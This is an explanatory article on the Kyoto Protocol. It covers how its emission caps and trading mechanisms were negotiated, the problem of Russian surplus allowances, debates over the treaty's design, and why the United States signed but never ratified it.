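# The Kyoto Protocol's binding emission caps and the collapse at Copenhagen

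## What the Kyoto Protocol was and what became of it

The Kyoto Protocol was an international treaty that put legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Governments adopted it on 11 December 1997 in Kyoto, Japan, as an addition to the United Nations climate convention of 1992. Each industrialised country had to keep its average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 within a set percentage of its 1990 level. Together, the limits amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

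The Protocol covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of synthetic industrial gas. Governments added up emissions of these gases on a common scale, based on how strongly each one warms the planet over a hundred years, so a country could make up for emitting too much of one by emitting less of another. It could also buy unused allowances from another capped country, or earn credits by paying for emission cuts abroad.

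The treaty took effect in 2005 without the United States, which had signed it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it and later withdrew. Governments tried and failed to agree on a binding successor at Copenhagen in December 2009. A smaller group of countries accepted a second round of caps for 2013 to 2020. By the time that round ended, governments had already moved to the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country writes its own pledge. The Protocol is still legally in force, but no country has had a cap under it since the end of 2020.

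### From a framework convention to a protocol

Governments often make environmental treaties in two stages. They first agree a framework convention, which states a goal, creates institutions and leaves precise duties for later. They then add a protocol, a further treaty with more detailed commitments. Each state must sign and ratify the protocol separately, according to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* says this two-stage approach makes treaty-making simpler and faster. It gives the example of the ozone layer, on which governments agreed a general convention in Vienna in 1985 and, two years later, the Montreal Protocol on the chemicals that destroy ozone.

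Climate negotiators took the same route. The goal of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the Convention) is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous human interference with the climate, but its text does not give that level as a number (United Nations, 1992). The Convention created a secretariat, two advisory bodies and a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting at which all member states take decisions. Every member had to compile an inventory of its emissions and run some kind of climate programme.

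The treaty placed further duties only on the countries listed in its Annex I. The list has 36 entries: the rich countries of the time, the European Economic Community, and eleven formerly communist states, including Russia and Ukraine, which the treaty treats more leniently because they were moving to market economies. Governments drew up the list in 1992. By 2008, about 50 countries outside it had higher incomes per head than the poorest Annex I countries with Kyoto caps, according to a report by the economists Joseph Aldy and Robert Stavins for a project on climate agreements at Harvard's Belfer Center.

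The common summary of the Convention, that it asked industrialised countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, is fair, but the wording is much softer. One subparagraph recognises that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. The next names 1990 but sets no date. Its only firm obligation is to report on policies and projected emissions, "with the aim of" returning to the 1990 level, so a country that missed the aim broke no rule.

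The drafters required the Conference of the Parties to review, at its first session, whether the two subparagraphs were adequate. When it met in Berlin in the spring of 1995, few developed countries were on course to come close to their 1990 levels (Wold, Hunter and Powers, *Climate Change and the Law*, 2013). On 7 April the Conference concluded that the commitments were "not adequate" and opened negotiations on stronger ones. The text of this decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its First Session* (1995).

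The Mandate settled much of the negotiations' scope before anyone had discussed individual countries' targets. It required negotiators to aim for "quantified limitation and reduction objectives" for Annex I countries, within time-frames such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and to work out policies and measures for the same countries. They were to introduce no new commitments for other countries, and to finish in 1997, in time for the Conference's third session in Kyoto.

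A group of developing countries wrote the first draft of the Mandate, and the final text largely kept their reasons: developed countries had produced most past and current emissions, emissions per head in poor countries were still low, and the Convention already held that developed countries should take the lead. An alliance of small island states had gone further by proposing a complete protocol, with a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Under the Mandate, that proposal was included in the talks, but it found little support there.

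The Berlin meeting left open whether the result would be "a protocol or another legal instrument". Members could have amended the Convention instead, but an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of all members have accepted it. A protocol sets its own conditions for taking effect, and only states that join it take decisions under it. A state can therefore stay out of the protocol while remaining in the Convention with a full vote in its Conference, as the United States eventually did.

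### What it takes to bind a state

Ratification, not signature, binds a government to the terms of a treaty like Kyoto. Signing shows that the government is willing to continue the process, and it creates a modest duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. To ratify, the government gets whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal document, in Kyoto's case with the UN Secretary-General. Some governments use "acceptance", "approval" or "accession" instead, with the same legal effect.

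Even after ratifying a treaty, a state may have to wait to become a party. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Most treaties with many members come into force only after enough states have ratified them, a condition known as the entry-into-force threshold. The 1992 Convention needed 50 ratifications, from any states. Kyoto's threshold also depended on how much the ratifying countries emitted, which gave large emitters leverage that they had not had over the Convention. Fiji ratified the Protocol in September 1998 but did not become a party until February 2005.

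For a capped country, the obligation ran over a commitment period, a block of years that counts as one. The first was 2008 to 2012. The total a country could emit in those five years, before any trading, was its assigned amount:

assigned amount = percentage in the treaty × emissions in 1990 × 5

The percentages are in the Protocol's Annex B, which lists nearly the same countries as Annex I. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted 92 per cent, for example, had an assigned amount of 460 million tonnes over five years. It could emit 100 million in a cold year or a boom year, so long as the other four averaged 90 million. The five-year period gave governments some slack for weather and recessions, but it also meant that nobody could establish a breach until the period was over.

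A treaty like Kyoto can fall short because states stay out of it or because members break their promises. Aldy, Barrett and Stavins (2003), in *13+1*, a comparison of Kyoto with thirteen rival proposals, define participation as whether a country is a party to the treaty, and compliance as how fully a party carries out its obligations. A state can free-ride by staying out or by failing to comply, enjoying a safer climate while others pay for it.

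Each country has an incentive to cut emissions by less than would be best for the world. Suppose that avoiding one tonne of emissions prevents 50 dollars of damage worldwide, including 5 dollars within a given country. Acting alone, that country will make only the cuts that cost it 5 dollars a tonne or less, even though the world would benefit from cuts costing up to 50. A treaty has to close that gap, and there is no world government to force states to make the additional cuts.

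High participation and good compliance do not by themselves prove that a treaty works, because governments can weaken the terms until everyone joins and complies but emissions hardly change. Aldy and colleagues contrast "narrow but deep" agreements, in which a few states do a lot, with "broad but shallow" ones, in which nearly all states do a little. They lean towards the broad kind because the cost of each further cut rises steeply and because production can move from capped countries to uncapped ones. Kyoto was a narrow agreement that was meant to require deep cuts from some of its members.

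### Targets and timetables, and three other designs

Kyoto's design is usually called "targets and timetables", meaning that a treaty sets a numerical target for each state and a deadline for meeting it. Wold and colleagues point out that the Berlin Mandate's phrase about quantified objectives was a new term for the same thing. Such a regime is top-down because states negotiate each other's duties jointly.

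The Protocol let each country decide how to meet its emission cap. The Mandate had asked for policies as well as caps, but the Protocol lists policies only as examples, after the words "such as", including energy efficiency, renewable energy and the removal of subsidies (United Nations, 1997). The Belfer Center report counts this freedom among Kyoto's strengths and credits it with doing much to make agreement possible among so many countries.

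The same report describes a plan that sets caps for every country through 2100 by formula instead of negotiation. Richer countries do more, latecomers have to catch up, and all countries move slowly towards equal emissions per head. A later version by the economists Valentina Bosetti and Jeffrey Frankel, summarised in Olmstead (2012), aims to hold carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to 460 parts per million. Some complaints about Kyoto, such as its short horizon and its division of the world into two classes, therefore apply only to its version of targets and timetables, not to the approach in general.

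One alternative is for states to agree on policies. They could adopt the same efficiency standard for an industry, or fund research together and then require the resulting technology. The argument for this is that a government controls its laws far better than its country's emissions, which also depend on growth, fuel prices and the weather. Scott Barrett, an economist and a co-author of *13+1*, proposed a treaty system like this. He expected technical standards to spread partly by themselves, because a standard becomes more attractive to each country as more countries adopt it. The drawback is cost, because standards would miss parts of the economy where cuts are cheap and could lock countries into a technology that later turns out to be second-best.

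A common carbon price is technically one such agreed policy, but it has its own literature. In the economist Richard Cooper's version, all participating countries tax carbon at the same rate. Each government keeps its revenue, so money need not cross borders, though rich countries would probably have to pay poor ones to take part. Officials could collect the tax at a few points, such as refineries, gas pipelines and coal mines. Governments know the quantity of emissions in advance under a cap and the cost under a tax, but have to guess the other. The hardest problem to solve seems to be that a government could levy the carbon tax in full and quietly cut other taxes on the same industries until the effect was gone.

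National pledges are the bottom-up design. Each state writes down what it intends to do, and the treaty collects and publishes the pledges. Because states choose their own terms, they have little reason to stay out, but nothing in the design makes the pledges add up to enough. Olmstead illustrates this approach with the Cancún Agreements of 2010. The Belfer Center report, written two years before Cancún, warned against assuming that the least centralised approach must be the least effective, and gave linked regional carbon markets as its example.

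### Timeline, 1992 to 2020

Ratification dates are the days on which governments deposited their documents with the UN.

- 9 May 1992: Governments adopt the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York.
- June 1992: The Convention opens for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.
- 21 March 1994: The Convention enters into force.
- 7 April 1995: The Conference of the Parties adopts the Berlin Mandate.
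- 25 July 1997: The US Senate passes the Byrd-Hagel resolution on the terms of any climate treaty.
- 11 December 1997: Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol.
- 12 November 1998: The United States signs the Protocol.
- March 2001: President George W. Bush announces that the United States will not ratify.
- November 2001: Governments complete the Protocol's detailed rules in Marrakesh.
- 31 May 2002: The European Community and its member states ratify.
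- 4 June 2002: Japan ratifies.
- 17 December 2002: Canada ratifies.
- 18 November 2004: Russia ratifies.
- 16 February 2005: The Protocol enters into force.
- December 2007: Governments adopt the Bali Action Plan, a two-year schedule for negotiating a further agreement.
- 1 January 2008: The first commitment period begins.
- December 2009: The Copenhagen conference ends without a binding treaty.
- December 2010: Governments adopt the Cancún Agreements.
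- December 2011: Governments meeting in Durban agree to negotiate, by 2015, an agreement that applies to all countries.
- December 2011: Canada gives notice that it will withdraw from the Protocol.
- December 2012: Governments meeting in Doha adopt a second round of caps.
- December 2012: Canada's withdrawal takes effect.
- 1 January 2013: The second commitment period begins.
- 12 December 2015: Governments adopt the Paris Agreement.
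- 4 November 2016: The Paris Agreement enters into force.
- 31 December 2020: The Doha amendment enters into force, on the day the second commitment period ends.

### The dispute over what failed

Analysts disagree about where in this sequence the problem arose. Some blame the Berlin Mandate's exemption for developing countries, which drew heavy criticism in the United States during the negotiations. Several of the proposals in *13+1* criticize the targets as "too little, too fast" because they required steep cuts from a few countries at short notice, with no long-term plan. Aldy and colleagues themselves mainly blame the weak incentives to join and comply. Others thought the approach was sound and were still arguing in 2008 for extending it beyond 2012.

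If the exemption was the mistake, the remedy is to cap more countries' emissions. But if states will free-ride on any demanding treaty without enforceable penalties, extending the caps only adds more countries that may stay out or miss their targets.

The following sections cover the steps of capping states by treaty in order: setting the caps, ratifying the treaty, bringing it into force, enforcing it, judging its results and renewing it. They then cover the same problem for frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time), where the states that host the main developers might also refuse a limit. Which of Kyoto's steps failed is still disputed.

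## Setting the caps: who was bound, and to what number

Annex B of the Protocol caps the emissions of 38 countries and the European Community at a percentage of their level in a base year, normally 1990. The cap is 92 per cent for the European Community and each of its fifteen members, which means a cut of 8 per cent. It is 93 per cent for the United States and 94 per cent for Japan and Canada, though Canada later gave up trying to meet it. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand are at 100 per cent, so they only had to stay at their base-year level. Norway (101 per cent), Australia (108 per cent) and Iceland (110 per cent) could increase their emissions.

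No formula produced these figures. Wold and colleagues attribute them to bargaining, and add that this disappointed developing countries the most. Those countries expected to face caps themselves one day and wanted a rule based on fairness. China, India and a number of African states already favoured allocating emission rights by population.

### Bargaining over the percentages

The four largest emitters on the list came to Kyoto with public offers, and three of them left with something different.

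| Party | Position before the conference | Final cap, average for 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 7.5% below 1990 by 2005, 15% below by 2010 | 8% below |
| United States | 1990 level by 2008–2012 | 7% below |
| Japan | 0–5% below 1990 by 2008–2012, depending on the economy | 6% below |
| Russia | 1990 level by 2010 | Base-year level |

For most of the talks, governments argued about whether every industrialised country should take the same percentage target. The United States and the EU wanted a single figure, although the EU meant to vary it among its own members. Australia, supported by Japan, Norway and Iceland, led the opposition, arguing that countries differed too much in their natural resources and energy use.

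The deadlock eased about halfway through the conference, when the American vice-president, Al Gore, arrived and publicly told his delegation to be flexible. Within days the United States said it would consider different targets for different countries. Japan then proposed that the EU should cut more than either Japan or the United States, and the EU complained that Japan, as host, was supposed to be building consensus. With two days left, the Americans had moved to a 3 per cent cut. They agreed to 7 per cent after a final session that ran almost nonstop for 48 hours.

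Governments also argued about which countries should have caps, even though the Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for developing countries. The climate-policy researcher Michael Grubb and colleagues described these exchanges in a 1999 book, which Wold and colleagues excerpt. The EU suggested widening the list to include South Korea and Mexico. It also wanted flat cuts from 1990 levels, so the suggestion alarmed countries whose emissions had grown by as much as 25 to 40 per cent since then. The United States proposed binding limits for all countries by a set date, perhaps 2005. At Kyoto, New Zealand proposed that developing countries accept caps for a later period if the rich countries met theirs first, which led to several hours of angry refusals.

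The conference chairman, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, had drafted a milder article that would let developing countries take on a cap voluntarily. At least 35 of them supported it. China, India, Brazil and the oil exporters opposed it, and many developing countries feared that rich states would use it to pressure them one at a time. Estrada withdrew the article on the last night. Without it, a developing country that wanted a cap would need a treaty amendment, which takes effect only when three-quarters of the parties accept it.

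### The European Union's joint cap

Article 4 of the Protocol lets a group of countries pool their caps and meet them jointly. Negotiators called this a bubble, and only the EU formed one. Its fifteen members each had a cap of 92 in Annex B, but they divided the cuts differently among themselves. Luxembourg took a 28 per cent cut, Germany and Denmark 21 per cent, and the United Kingdom 12.5 per cent. France and Finland had to hold their emissions steady. Spain could increase its emissions by 15 per cent, Greece by 25 and Portugal by 27. If the group missed its joint total, each member would be held to its own level in the sharing agreement, so Portugal would be judged against 127, not 92.

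Based on the emissions data behind the agreement, Germany had to cut 252 million tonnes a year and the United Kingdom 97 million. Their combined cut of 349 million tonnes exceeded the net cut of 336 million for all fifteen members, so the other thirteen could together emit slightly more than they had in 1990.

Wold and colleagues explain the larger cuts by high emissions per head. Germany and Britain could probably also offer big percentages because of changes that had little to do with the climate. In *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol*, the political scientist David Victor (2001) attributed most of the fall in European emissions during the 1990s to economic collapse and modernisation in eastern Germany, and part of the rest to Britain's switch from coal to gas and nuclear power. Even so, he did not think the EU was on course to meet its joint cap.

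### From a percentage to tonnes, and the origin of hot air

Article 3 converts each percentage into an assigned amount by multiplying it by base-year emissions and then by five. Two invented countries, neither with any climate policy, show how much depends on the base year. Country A is a formerly communist state whose heavy industry shrank after 1990, and Country B is a growing western economy. Amounts are in millions of tonnes.

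| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 200 | 200 |
| Annex B percentage | 100 | 94 |
| Assigned amount (five years) | 1,000 | 940 |
| Emissions, 2008–2012 | 700 | 1,050 |
| Balance | 300 spare | 110 short |

Countries A and B have agreed on paper to a 3 per cent cut, since their caps total 1,940 million tonnes, compared with 2,000 million at the 1990 rate. But they will emit only 1,750 million tonnes if they do nothing. Country B can buy 110 million tonnes of allowances from Country A, and both will then comply without the treaty having changed either country's emissions.

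EU officials called such surpluses "hot air", meaning allowances that a state can spare because its emissions fell below its cap for reasons other than climate policy. Russia had the most. UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) gives its base-year emissions as 3.323 billion tonnes. Russia's cap was 100 per cent of that level, so its assigned amount for the five years was 16.617 billion tonnes. It emitted 11.188 billion, about 5.43 billion tonnes less. Later efforts to save energy may explain some of that gap, but most of the fall in emissions came from the economic collapse of the early 1990s, before anyone had agreed a cap.

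The negotiators knew about the surplus, though they underestimated its size. In 2005 the US Energy Information Administration projected that Russia and Ukraine would have nearly 800 million tonnes of spare allowances a year by 2010, counting only emissions from fossil fuels. According to Wold and colleagues, the region's surplus could in theory have covered every cut required of the other capped countries.

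A later base year, such as 1995, would have removed much of this surplus, but it would also have given larger allowances to countries whose emissions had grown since 1990, including the United States. The Protocol let formerly communist countries apply to use a year other than 1990, and several did. Any capped country could also use 1995 for the three kinds of synthetic industrial gas, which loosened the caps on those gases because their emissions had risen quickly.

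### Four ways to raise a cap

The assigned amount was only a starting point. A country that expected to exceed it could add to it in four ways.

The simplest of the protocol's flexibility mechanisms was emissions trading, under Article 17. A capped country could sell part of its assigned amount to another, which lowered the seller's cap and raised the buyer's by the same amount, so the total for all capped countries didn't change. Each government kept a national registry of what it held, and the climate secretariat ran a central log that checked every transfer.

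Joint implementation, under Article 6, let a capped country earn credits by funding projects that cut emissions in another capped country. If Country B pays to modernise a power station in Country A, someone has to estimate how much the old station would have emitted. Country B receives credits for the difference between that estimate and the modernised station's emissions. Country A deducts the same number of tonnes from its assigned amount, so the overall total is again unchanged. This gives the host a reason not to exaggerate the savings, but only a weak one if it has more allowances than it can use. Projects in Russia and Ukraine produced more than two-thirds of the roughly 650 million credits issued by the end of the first period.

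The Clean Development Mechanism, under Article 12, did the same for projects in developing countries. These countries had no caps to deduct the credits from, so every credit increased the total that the capped countries could emit. A credit did not raise world emissions if the project really prevented a tonne of emissions, but it did if the investor would have built the project anyway. The Protocol therefore required reductions to be "additional" to any that would have happened without the project, and an executive board had to approve each project. Additionality was hard to verify because nobody can measure emissions that did not occur. During the first period the board registered over 5,200 projects in more than 80 countries and issued over a billion credits.

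The fourth source was forests, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. Under Article 3, countries had to count the net effect of planting new forests and clearing old ones since 1990. They could also choose to count other activities, such as managing existing forests or changing how farmers treat the soil, under rules that governments left for later. Most countries did not include forests in their base-year figure, so carbon absorbed by new trees counted as a gain against a base that ignored trees. Countries where land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990 included those emissions in their base, which raised their assigned amounts.

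The treaty left important terms undefined. American officials at one point suggested that replanting after logging should count as reforestation. Wold and colleagues roughly calculated that this alone could have been worth about 800 million tonnes in 2010, or 16 per cent of American emissions in 1990, without any change in forestry practice. Governments settled the forest rules only in 2001, after the American refusal to ratify had given some other countries more leverage.

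Country B, which was 110 million tonnes short, could now close the gap by buying 70 million from Country A and earning 15 million from joint implementation, 20 million from projects in developing countries and 5 million from forests:

940 + 70 + 15 + 20 + 5 = 1,050

The treaty said that trading and joint implementation should be "supplemental" to action at home, but it set no limit on how much a country could buy.

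### Why the United States wanted trading

By the end of 1999, American emissions were about 12 per cent above their 1990 level, and Victor expected them to rise by another 10 per cent by 2008. Against that trend, a cap at 7 per cent below 1990 meant a cut of around 30 per cent. He estimated that making the cut entirely at home could cost more than 1,000 dollars per household a year, because power stations, buildings and cars last for decades and owners would have to scrap many of them early. With unrestricted trading, the cost might fall to 100 dollars.

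The economic argument for emissions trading is widely accepted. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the cost of avoiding it varies a lot between countries. Hundreds of modelling studies have found that trading makes the total cost much smaller, according to *The Kyoto Mechanisms and Global Climate Change*, a report from the American climate policy group C2ES. The United States also had a model in its own market for sulphur emissions from power stations.

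In Grubb and colleagues' account, politics mattered as much as economics. Congress would never agree to deep cuts at home, and the EU would insist on a demanding American cap. The only way to satisfy both was to let the United States buy allowances abroad, and only Russia had enough to sell. During 1997 American officials visited Russia and its neighbours to explain how much money those countries could make from trading. By March, Russia had submitted a trading proposal with allowances based on 1990 levels.

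The EU suspected that the United States would buy hot air and do nothing at home. In June its ministers accepted trading in principle, provided it led to tougher caps. Japan worried that the United States would use its influence to buy the whole Russian surplus. Developing countries had a more fundamental objection, because they saw trading as handing out permanent rights to the atmosphere on the basis of past pollution. They also resented the prospect of Russia, an industrialised country, getting the main benefit.

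The dispute reached the floor at two in the morning on 11 December, after the conference should have ended. China and India rejected the paragraph on trading, and about a dozen other developing countries objected to it. At four o'clock Estrada stopped the session for consultations. He then read out a replacement of three short sentences, which allowed trading but left all the rules for later. He brought down his gavel while India was raising its flag to object. That night he also dropped the article on voluntary caps, which Grubb and colleagues regard as the other half of the bargain.

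The Clean Development Mechanism began as a Brazilian proposal, made in June 1997, to fine industrialised countries 10 dollars for each tonne by which they exceeded their caps and spend the money on projects in developing countries. A few negotiators noticed that a country that paid for enough projects to cancel out its excess would be doing almost exactly what the United States had wanted all along. American officials flew to Rio de Janeiro to work on the idea, and by the end of the Kyoto conference negotiators had turned the fine into an investment scheme.

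The United States got nearly everything it asked for on flexibility. The exception was "borrowing", which would have let a country use allowances from a future period.

### Victor's objection to promising quantities

Victor thought that this design would bring the treaty down. He argued first that a government which accepts a cap promises an outcome that it does not control and cannot forecast well. Within a few years of Kyoto, analysts had raised their emissions projections for the United States and found that Russia's emissions were lower than most of them had expected. His later book *Global Warming Gridlock* argues similarly that, because energy systems are expensive and slow to change, governments struggle to make credible promises about how fast they can make deep cuts.

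Governments that cannot be sure of hitting a number need a way to trade surpluses and shortfalls. Victor's main objection was that they would have to divide up the allowances before they could trade them. Allowances under a lasting system are a form of property, worth far more than one year's use, just as a house costs more than a year's rent. Victor put the Russian and Ukrainian windfall alone at perhaps 100 billion dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations, where he worked, summarised his estimate for the whole system as 2 trillion dollars. With so much at stake and the future so uncertain, each government would plan for its own worst case and demand a large share.

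National trading schemes usually avoid this problem by giving free permits to existing polluters, who would otherwise block the scheme. Victor argued that an international scheme could not do so for long, because developing countries would eventually have to join and would not accept shares based on past emissions. No one could guarantee property rights in the allowances either, because a country could sell its allowances, emit more than its remaining ones covered, and withdraw from the treaty before it was penalized.

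He thought diplomats had drawn the wrong lesson from the Montreal Protocol on ozone. That treaty also set targets and timetables, but it soon aimed to eliminate the main chemicals, so countries did not have to bargain over shares. It also exempted uses for which substitutes were too expensive, such as the propellant in asthma inhalers.

### The defence of Kyoto's flexibility

Grubb viewed the same features more favourably. In *The Kyoto Protocol* (2000), Grubb judged the treaty's structure far more economically efficient than that of any earlier global environmental agreement, because it gave countries flexibility. *The Economics of the Kyoto Protocol* (Grubb 2003) also stressed that its drafters had designed the treaty for the long term and that no treaty of comparable scope had used markets in this way. On this view, the drafters expected governments to misjudge their emissions and gave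 them several ways to cope.

A country can average its emissions over five years and save unused allowances for the next period. Trading helps with larger errors, because a country that grew faster than expected can buy allowances from one that grew more slowly. This is the most convincing part of the defence, since forecasting errors in different countries will partly cancel out. It applies to hot air too, because in purely accounting terms Russia's slump and America's boom were errors in opposite directions.

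The Kyoto system partly worked. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took part fully in the first period emitted more than their caps and had to use the trading mechanisms. The permit market opened even though Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, had predicted that trading would be "stillborn" because governments could not distribute permits worth trillions of dollars. Governments had already distributed the permits at Kyoto.

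Emissions trading opened without its largest expected buyer, so it never had to handle the transfers from the United States to Russia that Victor thought no western legislature would approve. He had also warned that countries far above their caps would ask for new terms or leave, and Canada left. The flexible rules were better suited to small errors than to large ones. Averaging over five years does little for a country whose emissions have grown for a decade between the negotiations and the start of the period. Such a country could still buy allowances to meet its cap, but many of them would be hot air.

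Victor proposed keeping caps and trading but adding a price ceiling. If allowances reached an agreed price, governments would sell as many extra ones as buyers wanted. No country would then face unlimited costs, and he expected governments to bargain less defensively over their shares. The drawback is that total emissions would no longer have a fixed limit, because they would depend on how many extra allowances governments sold.

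## Getting the largest emitter to ratify: why the United States did not

In 1990 the United States produced about 36 per cent of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Indonesian analyst Agus Sari in *Developing Country Participation* (2005). At Kyoto, its negotiators obtained emissions trading, a late start date and access to Russia's surplus allowances. The United States signed the treaty a year later, but no president ever asked the Senate to approve it.

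### The two-thirds rule

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 when all 100 vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which allows the president to go ahead, rather than on the treaty itself. The Senate can attach conditions or block a treaty by never holding a vote.

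A treaty that requires changes to American law needs an ordinary act of Congress as well as the Senate's consent. For Kyoto, that act would probably have meant a carbon price or new rules for fuel and power stations. *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements* (Bang, Hovi and Sprinz, 2012) puts the practical hurdles at 67 senators for consent, then 60 senators and 218 members of the House of Representatives for the law. The law needs 60 senators because a smaller majority cannot end a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote by prolonging debate.

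### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

On 25 July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference opened, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on the climate negotiations, with four Democrats and one Republican absent. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution expressed the "sense of the Senate" and had no legal force. Its text and the two-hour debate are in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997).

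The senators resolved that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that failed either of two conditions:

- If the agreement set new emission limits for Annex I countries, it also had to mandate "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
- It must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

They also wanted any such treaty to arrive with a detailed account of its costs and of the laws it would require.

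The 95 senators disagreed about what they were voting for. Byrd said developing countries' limits could start modestly and tighten as those countries grew richer, but that a promise to negotiate later was worthless. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought a country short of money or technology could have several extra years. Kerry called emissions trading vital to American interests, while Hagel opposed it in any form. Byrd believed human activity was probably warming the planet, but Hagel doubted there was a problem to solve. Kerry told the chamber that some of the sponsors did not want any treaty.

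The Kyoto text clearly failed the condition on developing countries:

| Wording in the resolution | What the Kyoto Protocol contained |
|---|---|
| New limits "for the Annex I Parties" | Caps for industrialised countries, including 93 per cent for the United States, so the condition applied |
| "also mandates" | No mandatory limit for any developing country |
| "new" | Article 10 restated the general duties that all countries already had under the 1992 Convention, and ruled out new ones for developing countries |
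| "specific scheduled commitments" | No number or date for any developing country; the Clean Development Mechanism paid for projects there without limiting national emissions |
| "within the same compliance period" | 2008 to 2012 for capped countries, nothing for the rest |

Sari recounts that American negotiators had said the Senate would not approve the treaty without the article on voluntary caps, which the chairman dropped. But that article would not have satisfied the Senate's resolution as written, because the resolution called for mandatory limits.

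It was harder to say whether Kyoto would do "serious harm" because the resolution set no threshold. The administration had promised an economic model for more than a year and gave up on it a week before the vote. Hagel relied instead on outside figures, including an estimate by the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, that the treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. In a January 1998 speech (Congressional Record, 1998), Byrd said that Kyoto met neither condition, though his main economic complaint was that nobody could yet tell him the cost. He saw "virtually no chance" of a two-thirds vote.

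Developing countries had reasons to refuse besides their low emissions per head. Supporters of early action promised that foreign money would follow. But rich countries had said in 1992 that they would raise aid to 0.7 per cent of national income, and aid had fallen instead. Sari thinks this badly damaged trust.

### Signature in 1998, rejection in 2001

Byrd praised the American negotiators but asked President Bill Clinton not to sign yet. He worried that developing countries would see a signature as proof that the tough talk was over, and would hold out. *Signing Kyoto Protocol*, a 6 February memo from Clinton's advisers (Stern, McGinty and colleagues, 1998), listed options that included signing in March, when the treaty opened for signature, and waiting until after the November conference in Buenos Aires.

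The Clinton administration signed the Protocol during that conference. On 12 November 1998, the American diplomat Peter Burleigh added the sixtieth signature at UN headquarters, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Late-breaking news*. *U.S. Signs Protocol on Greenhouse Gases* (Lobe, 1998) reported that Argentina and Kazakhstan had just pledged to limit their emissions and that Washington hoped others would follow.

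*Statement by Vice President Gore* (Gore, 1998), issued the same day, stressed that signing imposed no obligations. The administration would not send the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. Nobody ever defined that phrase, and it was looser than the Senate's wording, since a country could participate meaningfully without accepting a mandatory limit. A separate White House statement (1998) gave a more practical reason for signing, which was to keep a strong American role while governments finished the treaty's rules.

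Republican leaders suspected that the administration might carry out the treaty by regulation, without the Senate's approval. In March 1998 three of them, including Hagel, asked Clinton to confirm his chief negotiator's testimony that the administration would not do this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Et Tu, Kyoto* (1998).

George W. Bush settled the question of ratification on 13 March 2001 in a letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators, which the White House published as *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001). He opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These objections matched the two Byrd-Hagel conditions, and he cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote. He also rejected mandatory carbon dioxide limits for American power stations because of the likely rise in electricity prices,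 energy shortages in California and what he called the incomplete state of the science.

Other governments later brought the treaty into force without the United States. Byrd did not welcome the withdrawal. He told the Senate in August 2001 that he had urged Bush to stay in the negotiations, according to the Congressional Record's *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* (2001).

### Two-level games

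Political scientists had reason to find this puzzling. Robert Putnam's 1988 paper *Diplomacy and domestic politics* set out the theory of two-level games, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home who must approve the result. The agreements that could win approval at home make up a country's "win-set". Every country can ratify a deal only if it lies in all the win-sets, so negotiators should not waste time on anything else.

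A negotiator with a small win-set, whose legislature will reject most deals, can use that constraint to demand concessions from everyone else. But the government also risks what Putnam called involuntary defection, when it agrees to a treaty in good faith and then cannot get it ratified. The Senate's two-thirds rule makes both outcomes more likely for the United States.

Read literally, the Byrd-Hagel resolution required mandatory limits for developing countries and the Berlin Mandate ruled them out, so no treaty could satisfy both. The theory would therefore imply either a failed conference or a treaty openly written for the other countries. Instead, governments agreed on a treaty that included an American cap, and the United States signed it.

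### What 26 insiders thought

The political scientists Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans for *Why the United States did not become a party*. All had taken part in the climate talks or followed them closely. The researchers first asked each person an open question about what had happened, then read out three possible explanations, each of which drops one assumption of the theory, and asked for comments.

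One explanation was that foreign delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. Several Europeans said this was at least partly right. A German recalled a general belief that a determined American president could override the Senate, and another said that parliaments often pass resolutions that governments ignore. Some could not tell whether the Americans had a real problem at home or were bluffing. An American interviewee said that anyone who doubted a unanimous vote did not understand the US system. To pass in that Senate, Kyoto would have needed votes from at least 62 of the 95 senators who had voted for the resolution.

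The interviewers also suggested that Europeans had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it, in the hope that the Americans would join later. Some Germans partly agreed, because their ministers could not have gone home with a much weaker deal. Most interviewees rejected the idea. Europeans had conceded emissions trading and much else to keep the United States in, and many delegates thought the treaty would be worth little without the Americans. Two interviewees said the idea became popular only after 2001, mostly because it helped environmentalists make sense of the American exit.

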